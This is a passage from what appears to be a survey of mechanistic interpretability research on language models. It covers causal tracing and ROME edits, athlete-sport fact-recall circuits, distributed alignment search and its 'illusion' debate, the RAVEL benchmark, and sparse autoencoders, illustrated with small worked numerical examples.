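The clearest link was in Fact Forcing with restricted training, where the trace explained about 3% more, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute this stronger link to the noised subject, because neither the choice of answer nor the direction of the change made much difference in the other tasks. Even in Fact Forcing, always picking an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

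### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Causal tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, and these need not match the weights that can change the answer when edited. Hase and colleagues therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough "Sweden" written at one layer might override "Spain" written at others. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They also see a difficulty with this idea, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

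An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after every layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first token connected with South Africa reached the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. However, the example covers only one prompt.

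Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on the prompt's wording. For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris", tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20.

The link between tracing and editing may also vary between models. Park and Jo compared the two layer by layer, rather than fact by fact, in their masked diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. They therefore chose where to edit by testing edits directly. Other researchers still rely on traces. The editing method *Moir* (2026) uses the seven neighbouring layers with the largest combined tracing effect.

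### Successful edits at random heads

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

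Wang and Veitch first repeated this experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did clearly better, but this doesn't necessarily show that they are special, because the method for choosing the direction used the same activations as the method for choosing the heads and may have worked badly elsewhere. They then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for each set of heads. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one trained across all the heads, but it often worked just as well at random heads.

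They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the full training, though the linear classifier had not been especially accurate on any of them. Truthfulness can't be located in one particular head if several unrelated heads control it equally well.

Each edit wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so even a single-head edit could use information from other heads. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes.

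Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit shows only that editing that site can change the behaviour. Showing that the model normally produces the behaviour there requires showing at least that the site is necessary, or that the best available edit works better there than at random sites.

### Five layers that recall an athlete's sport

The second way to examine a site is to take it apart. *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from late 2023 by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to explain a fact-recall circuit down to its neurons. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their data covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

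The Google DeepMind team simplified the circuit by working backwards from its end. They found that head 20 in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. Multiplying the head's OV matrix by the matrix that computes the model's output scores gives a direction for each sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a classifier built from these directions, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

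The same classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied after layer 6. The text before the name and the attention heads from layer 2 onwards made little difference. For two-token names, the first two layers mostly just add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The model therefore identifies the sport mainly in five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6. With the rest of the model reduced to simple operations, these five layers recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

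This result is much more precise than a peak on a heatmap. The team knew what entered the five layers, what came out, and which direction in that output later parts of the model used, but they still had to explain how the layers turned a name into a sport.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The task can't be linear. If a linear function $f$ gives a basketball score for each name, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

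because the same four name parts appear on both sides. High scores for the two real players would force a high score for at least one of the invented ones. The layers must respond to particular combinations of first name and surname.

A single neuron can do this. If its input is 1 for "Michael" plus 1 for "Jordan" minus 1, then after a ReLU it is active only when both are present. On the team's first hypothesis, many neurons each recognise such combinations directly and write everything known about the athlete. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

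- The five layers should work independently of one another. In fact, blocking the connections between them clearly reduced performance, especially those from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that feed the sport-reading head should detect the combinations themselves. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the response to the combination came from its own nonlinearity. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

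Under the second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", the first few layers scramble each name into a distinct vector, so that even names with the same surname get dissimilar vectors. Later layers then match these vectors to sports. The early layers did break up much of the linear structure. But if they only scrambled names, the sport should be impossible to read from them, and they should treat invented names like real ones. Instead, the sport became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, and the MLP layers produced longer vectors for known names. The results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport. The team found this version very hard to disprove.

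They did find one neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's prediction loss on these players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

The researchers judged that they had mostly failed at their ambitious goal of fully explaining how the five layers work. They think the task may be the reason. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help to work out what George Brett plays, so the model has to memorise each case, and the intermediate steps need not mean anything to a person. Their data may also have been too limited, since they studied only 1,500 facts and the five layers have about 50,000 neurons. They suggest treating such layers as a lookup table and studying their outputs.

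### Editing the lookup layers

Even this partial explanation was useful for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three larger models to assign new sports to 16 or 64 athletes. They trained only some of the weights, which they chose either by causal tracing or by finding the MLP layers where the sport becomes readable. The number of weights was the same either way.

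When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format, edits to the lookup layers gave the new sport more than 40% more often than the alternatives. They then retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back when causal tracing had chosen where to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers. A classifier could also read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited where causal tracing pointed. This test is less independent, because a similar classifier had helped to choose the lookup layers.

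Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They argue that it favours the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer, and that editing these parts leaves the fact available to other prompts. Editing the lookup layers did not always work better, however. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to another, such as golf, most choices of which weights to edit worked about equally well.

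### One answer from several sources

Reading the sport from the name is only part of how the model reaches its answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) split each head's output by the token it came from, which is possible because a head adds up contributions from different positions. For prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia 2.8B used some heads that read mainly from the subject, some that read mainly from the relation, "is in the country of", and some that read from both. MLP layers also raised the scores of many countries.

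A simplified example shows how these contributions combine:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

Neither source singles out Italy on its own, but their sum does. The subject heads also add their information when it is irrelevant. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

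The logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would hide the contribution from "country", although the model can't rank "Italy" above "Rome" without it. Knowing that a head raises the logit for "Italy" also doesn't show whether it does so because of the word "Colosseum" or the word "country". Chughtai and colleagues could separate the two effects by source token, but they warn that this may mislead in longer prompts, where models move information between positions.

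### Two ways to build an MLP that recalls facts

Instead of taking a trained model apart, one can build a network that stores facts and see what its parts look like. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula for the weights of such an MLP. Each fact links a key vector $k_i$, such as "France", to a value vector $v_i$, such as "Paris". Each neuron multiplies two random projections of the input, and the output weights add up the contributions of all the facts. Up to a constant factor, the result is approximately

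$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot x)^2$$

Suppose the keys for France and Japan have length one and a dot product of 0.2. Given the key for France, the MLP returns the vector for Paris plus 0.04 times the vector for Tokyo. The answer is correct as long as the sum of these extra terms over all the other facts stays small enough. Every neuron takes part in storing every fact, so no neuron stands for France or Paris.

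For $F$ facts with randomly spread vectors, this design needs a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$. This is the best possible rate, and researchers have measured the same rate in language models. Garcia and colleagues argue that storing facts in individual neurons would be less efficient. If trained models store facts in a similar way to this design, that would help explain why the DeepMind team found so little in single neurons. But ordinary training produced MLPs that needed several times fewer weights than the best constructed ones, so training must produce a better arrangement than the formula does.

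Editing works very well when researchers choose where a model stores its facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that held facts about books and their authors, then replaced the MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The edit scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. In an earlier version of this work, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer. Otherwise, the transformer could have bypassed the MLP or stored the facts elsewhere, as ordinary language models can.

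A model can also need an MLP to recall facts that the MLP doesn't store. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the subjects' input vectors could change during training, each vector came to encode the answers to all the questions about its subject, added together. The MLP only selected the answer to the question being asked. To test this, they froze the MLP, invented new facts, and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded them. Without further training, the MLP selected the correct answer for many of the new facts. When they instead fixed the subjects' vectors at random values during training, the model had to store the facts in its other weights.

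Damaging the MLP would disrupt recall in both kinds of model, and a trace could point to it in both. But one model's MLP stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while the other's only selects the capital from what the vector for France already holds. Ravfogel and colleagues could tell the difference because they could replace all the facts while keeping the MLP fixed. In five pretrained language models, they found that a linear classifier can often read a subject's properties from the residual stream at the subject's last token. They had no comparable causal test for those models, so how much of their recall is lookup and how much is selection remains open.

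In the athletes' circuit, researchers could interpret only the output, in which each sport has a direction that a later head reads. They derived these directions from that head's weights, and could not have found them just by knowing that the lookup takes place in layers 2 to 6.

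## Interventions on single directions inside an activation

A researcher who knows which direction represents a property, such as the sport in the athletes' circuit, can patch only that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This tests one property instead of everything at a position or in a layer. Finding the right direction is hard because patching a wrong one can also change the model's answer, as in the earlier tower example.

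### Patching along one direction

Suppose $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations at the same place in runs on prompts A and B, and $v$ is a direction of length one. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Patching a single direction $v$ replaces B's value along $v$ with A's and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. A subspace patch does the same for each of several mutually perpendicular directions, which together span the subspace.

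For example, suppose the three coordinates stand for "tower", "in Seattle" and "museum". The Space Needle has the activation (2, 3, 0) and the Louvre has (0, 0, 2). Replacing the Louvre's whole activation with the Space Needle's transfers all three coordinates. Patching only the second gives (0, 3, 2), which represents a museum in Seattle. If the model now answers "Seattle", the "tower" feature can't be the reason, because the patch did not transfer it.

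Here the directions line up with the coordinates, but in a real model they may not. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers could in principle test all $2^n$ sets of $n$ neurons. For other directions, however, researchers need an outside tool to propose candidates.

### Learning the direction from a hypothesis

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), a tool for intervening on directions inside an activation. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, written as a small causal model with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

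They illustrate this with a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. The hypothesis is that it stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then combines them. The network has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is "false". On (1, 1), they are (0.60, 1.28) and the output is "true".

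Now take $V_1$ from the second run and put it into the first. Both variables are then 1, so the hypothesis predicts "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The first neuron is therefore not $V_1$. But rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees gives new coordinates

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$$

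which equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping $y_1$ and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is "true", as predicted. The network does follow the algorithm, but each variable is spread over both neurons.

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. Take two inputs, and work out what the algorithm would output on the first if one variable had its value from the second.
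2. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, swap the coordinates assigned to that variable, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish its computation, and adjust the rotation so that the output moves towards the algorithm's prediction.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and coordinates that belong to no variable keep their original values. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. In the original method, researchers choose by hand how many coordinates each variable gets. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

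Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS aligned this algorithm with the first layer with an accuracy of 1.00, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. They also tested a rival hypothesis, in which the network only stores the first object and does the rest in one step, and its accuracy stayed near 0.50 in every layer.

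They also tested whether each variable could be split further. In the object-pair task, the part of the activation that encoded "the first pair matches" did not contain a separate code for the first object. The result was different for BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98, into codes for the two words themselves. The apparent relation feature was a pair of word identities, from which later layers could compute the relation. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the named variable can't be split into simpler features.

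### Changing a city's country but not its language

A subspace that controls one property may control others as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test a proposed "continent" subspace, they patch it from a text about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia". They also make the same patch in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French".

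The cause score is the percentage of patches that change the target attribute as intended. The isolation score is the percentage that leave another attribute alone, averaged over all the others. Ordinary DAS trains only for the first. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that trains for both. The results for cities not used in training, with patches to the residual stream of Llama2-7B at the last token of the name, were:

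| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| **Average** | **73.0** | **51.3** | **57.1** | **89.8** |

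The subspace that ordinary DAS found for "country" changed the country 83.8% of the time, but it left another attribute intact only 30.1% of the time. Testing only the country would have made it look like a good country feature. Multi-task training raised the isolation score to 82.7 but made the patch change the country less reliably.

Even then, changing the country tended to change the language, and changing either latitude or longitude affected the other. Language and continent could be changed independently. The isolation score averages over five attributes, so a high value can hide a failure on one of them. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together.

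The overall score is the average of cause and isolation. Across all five kinds of entity, multi-task DAS scored 60.1 on unseen entities and 65.6 on unseen prompts, ahead of every other method tested, including sparse autoencoders. A patch that did nothing would score about 50, because it would have almost perfect isolation but make none of the intended changes, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Swapping the whole activation scored about 40. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS scored 49.5, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over to new verbs.

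The subspaces were also large. Multi-task DAS could do well with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of the 4,096 in Llama2-7B's residual stream, but 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked better for most attributes. Larger subspaces generally changed both the target attribute and the other attributes more often. A "country" subspace of this size could contain many finer features.

### How an unused direction can change the answer

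A direction can also pass a patching test although the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first neuron records the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third neuron carries the number from input to output.

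The network's activations are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. If we run it on 1 and patch in the first neuron's activation from the run on 5, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output is still 1. Patching the second neuron changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the third gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.

Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds

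$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,\ 1,\ 0)}{\sqrt2} = (2,\ 2,\ 0)$$

and the activation becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had patched the third neuron. The first neuron supplies the difference between the runs, and the patch transfers half of it to the second neuron, which can act on the output. In a normal run, nothing follows this route.

DAS looks for directions that change the output in the desired way, so its training can reward this combination as much as the real one.

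### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name mover heads by passing on whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the neurons of layer 8's MLP. Earlier circuit analysis had shown that this MLP contributes very little to the task.

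They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which the model's preference for the right name fell. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Neurons of MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
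| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part of it that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Swapping the activation along a single direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but swapping all the layer's neurons had a slight opposite effect. Removing the part of the direction that did nothing by itself also eliminated most of the large effect. The small network behaves in the same way.

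In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the ignored part. Makelov and colleagues had to define "ignored" more loosely there, as whatever the queries of the three name movers don't read, because every part of the stream can affect at least one later component. They also calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses.

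Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The layer's neurons respond to whatever is in the residual stream, so their activations differ between the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, the layer then compresses 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity with no effect on the layer's output. Changing the activations along some other direction can still write almost any vector into the stream. The layer doesn't need to have learned anything about the task for this to happen. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

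### Facts and weight edits

The same method found directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL where patching made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches failed when the ignored part of each direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This could explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing shows little effect, as Hase and colleagues found. A ROME edit adds a fixed vector to an MLP layer's output, scaled by how active a certain combination of neurons is. A patch along one direction does nearly the same. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a change along one direction, once they allowed vectors of any length. Removing the ignored part of that direction reduced the success score from as much as 1 to below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through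 a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply: a discovery or an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion" and dispute both the test and the experiments.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is plainly the right answer. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this shorter vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test would classify the third neuron as illusory.

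However, the result depends on the vector's length. The patch formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. Rescaling closes the gap here, although Wu and colleagues state that it would widen it. It also closes the gap for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and the part of each candidate that affects the output points along it. The small network is therefore a poor place to try any version of the test. In GPT-2's MLP layer, where the output has 768 dimensions, the parts of two candidates that affect the output can point in different directions.

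Wu and colleagues' second argument is that linear algebra gives no reason to treat one way of splitting an activation as the true description. The small network's activation can also be split along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and the third neuron, which contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output. On this view, the "misleading" direction does carry the number, and another direction cancels it.

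Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility and admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2. Strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, yet by their argument, every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. The result with random weights seems to be their best evidence, since training can't have put a meaningful pair of features in random weights.

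The third dispute is over how to measure the effect. Patching the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They usually see far higher values, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. They also show that a percentage of preference can mislead. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference has gone, but the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

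Wu and colleagues' objection to the fact experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. The name-position result doesn't have this problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and sentences.

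Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment and got almost the same figures, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also found that each head in layer 8 scored 0% on its own and the two most important heads together scored under 20%, although the combined attention output reached 48%. Testing only one head at a time would therefore have missed the signal that the heads carry together.

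In this case, both groups therefore trust DAS more in the residual stream than in an MLP layer, though for different reasons. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS at bottlenecks like the residual stream, which all earlier information at a position must pass through. They also recommend checking the direction by other means, such as looking at which components write to it and read from it.

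The problem isn't limited to dormant directions. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model that uses one direction for whether a subject is singular or plural, and also has an extra neuron with no causal role. Suppose this neuron records the subject's gender, and two subjects agree in number but differ by 2 on the neuron. Patching along the direction halfway between the number direction and the neuron then shifts the activation by 1 along the number direction, so the subject's gender would seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

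### What happens when the map need not be linear

DAS assumes that variables lie along straight directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders share this assumption, because they also measure a feature by projecting the activation onto a line. Some representations may not be linear, and replacing the rotation with any reversible function would allow for them. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm that solves the task then fits almost any network that solves it, so the test loses its value.

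The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that no two of them produce the same activation in any layer. It also assumes that every layer has some activation for each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible function can identify the input from the activation and assign it whatever values the algorithm calls for. After a swap, the inverse function only has to pick an activation that leads to the predicted output. The function therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using the network's activations as little more than labels for the inputs.

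The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible functions and tested them on new examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear functions, this difference vanished, and every layer seemed to contain the variables. A non-linear function also reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

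The experiments on the John and Mary task used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, but the non-linear functions reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose with the model's own performance, as they should in a useful test.

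Alignments for the hypothesis that the network stores only the first object scored near 50% even with non-linear functions. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the functions being too small. Rotations can also give misleading results. Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS, which uses rotations, could partly control a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input, but not if the layer was small. A high score is weaker evidence about the network when the search has more freedom, so a random network of the same size is a useful control.

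It is unclear how much an analysis misses by using only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known examples of causal variables that pretrained large language models represent non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. *Parasite Features* reports growing evidence for non-linear encoding in neural networks generally.

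### The variable has to be named first

Researchers who already suspect that a model uses a certain variable can test this causally and directly with DAS. It can show whether a subspace at the last token of "Space Needle" controls the city, and whether the same subspace works for landmarks outside the training data. It can also count against a hypothesis, as it did against the idea that a network stored only the first object.

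*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an alignment with one given causal model. The researcher has to collect pairs of prompts, know what the model should answer after each swap, and name the variables, so DAS can't find a variable that nobody thought of.

This also limits the tests of isolation. RAVEL checks a "country" subspace against five other attributes of a city. If intervening on the subspace also changed the model's answers about the city's population or climate, the score would be the same.

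## Sparse dictionary learning and causal tests on its features

Sparse dictionary learning reverses the order of distributed alignment search. Researchers first learn a large set of directions from the model's activations, without deciding what any of them should mean. They then work out which concept each direction represents and test whether the model uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

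A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, using

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

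Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $e_i$ is the direction the encoder uses to detect it, and $d_i$ is the direction the decoder uses to write it. The offsets $b_i$ and $b$ are also learned, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

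The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, because one direction per dimension would be too few if the model stores features in superposition. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

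### One activation, decomposed

Suppose an SAE has learned a dictionary of the three directions from the earlier superposition example, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane: $d_1$ ("in Seattle"), $d_2$ ("tower") and $d_3$ ("museum"). Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions and that all offsets are zero.

Given the activation (3, 0), the ReLU again removes the interference, so the encoder returns strengths of 3, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 3 × (1, 0), which is exact. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 4, 1 and 1 would also give (3, 0). With $\lambda = 0.2$, the training objective compares possible descriptions as follows:

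| Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4, 1, 1 | (3, 0) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.9, 0, 0 | (2.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |

The penalty rules out the description that uses all three features. It also makes a strength of 2.9 score slightly better than the true strength of 3. Templeton and colleagues call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage" and believe it significantly harms SAEs.

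Now suppose that "in Seattle" and "tower" are both present with strength 2, so the activation is (1, 1.73). As before, the encoder finds the right pair at half strength, giving 1, 1 and 0. The reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), which leaves the other half of the activation as error. A slower method that searched through combinations of features would find the right strengths, 2, 2 and 0. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided such methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* because they worried that a powerful search could recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it is less likely to recover such features.

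### From active texts to a label

Training produces features as numbered directions without names. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automated this with two OpenAI models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature was very active and asked it to explain when the feature is active. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, half chosen for high activity and half at random. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

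The first five features in one dictionary had scores ranging from −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one that GPT-4 linked to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. On average, dictionary features scored higher than random directions, single coordinates of the residual stream, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

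A feature's label can easily be too broad or too narrow. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not represent typing errors in general. Because it was active on division by zero as well, they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

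A feature's label usually fits its strong activations better than its weak ones. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature is active every time its concept appears.

Even a perfect label only describes a correlation between the feature and the text. The SAE learns from activations alone, not from their effect on the output, so a feature labelled "in Seattle" might reflect a pattern in the texts that later layers ignore. Because training doesn't use these effects, researchers can use them as an independent check. If changing the "in Seattle" feature changes the answer in a way that fits its label, the label also describes the feature's effect on the output.

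### Patching features to change a name

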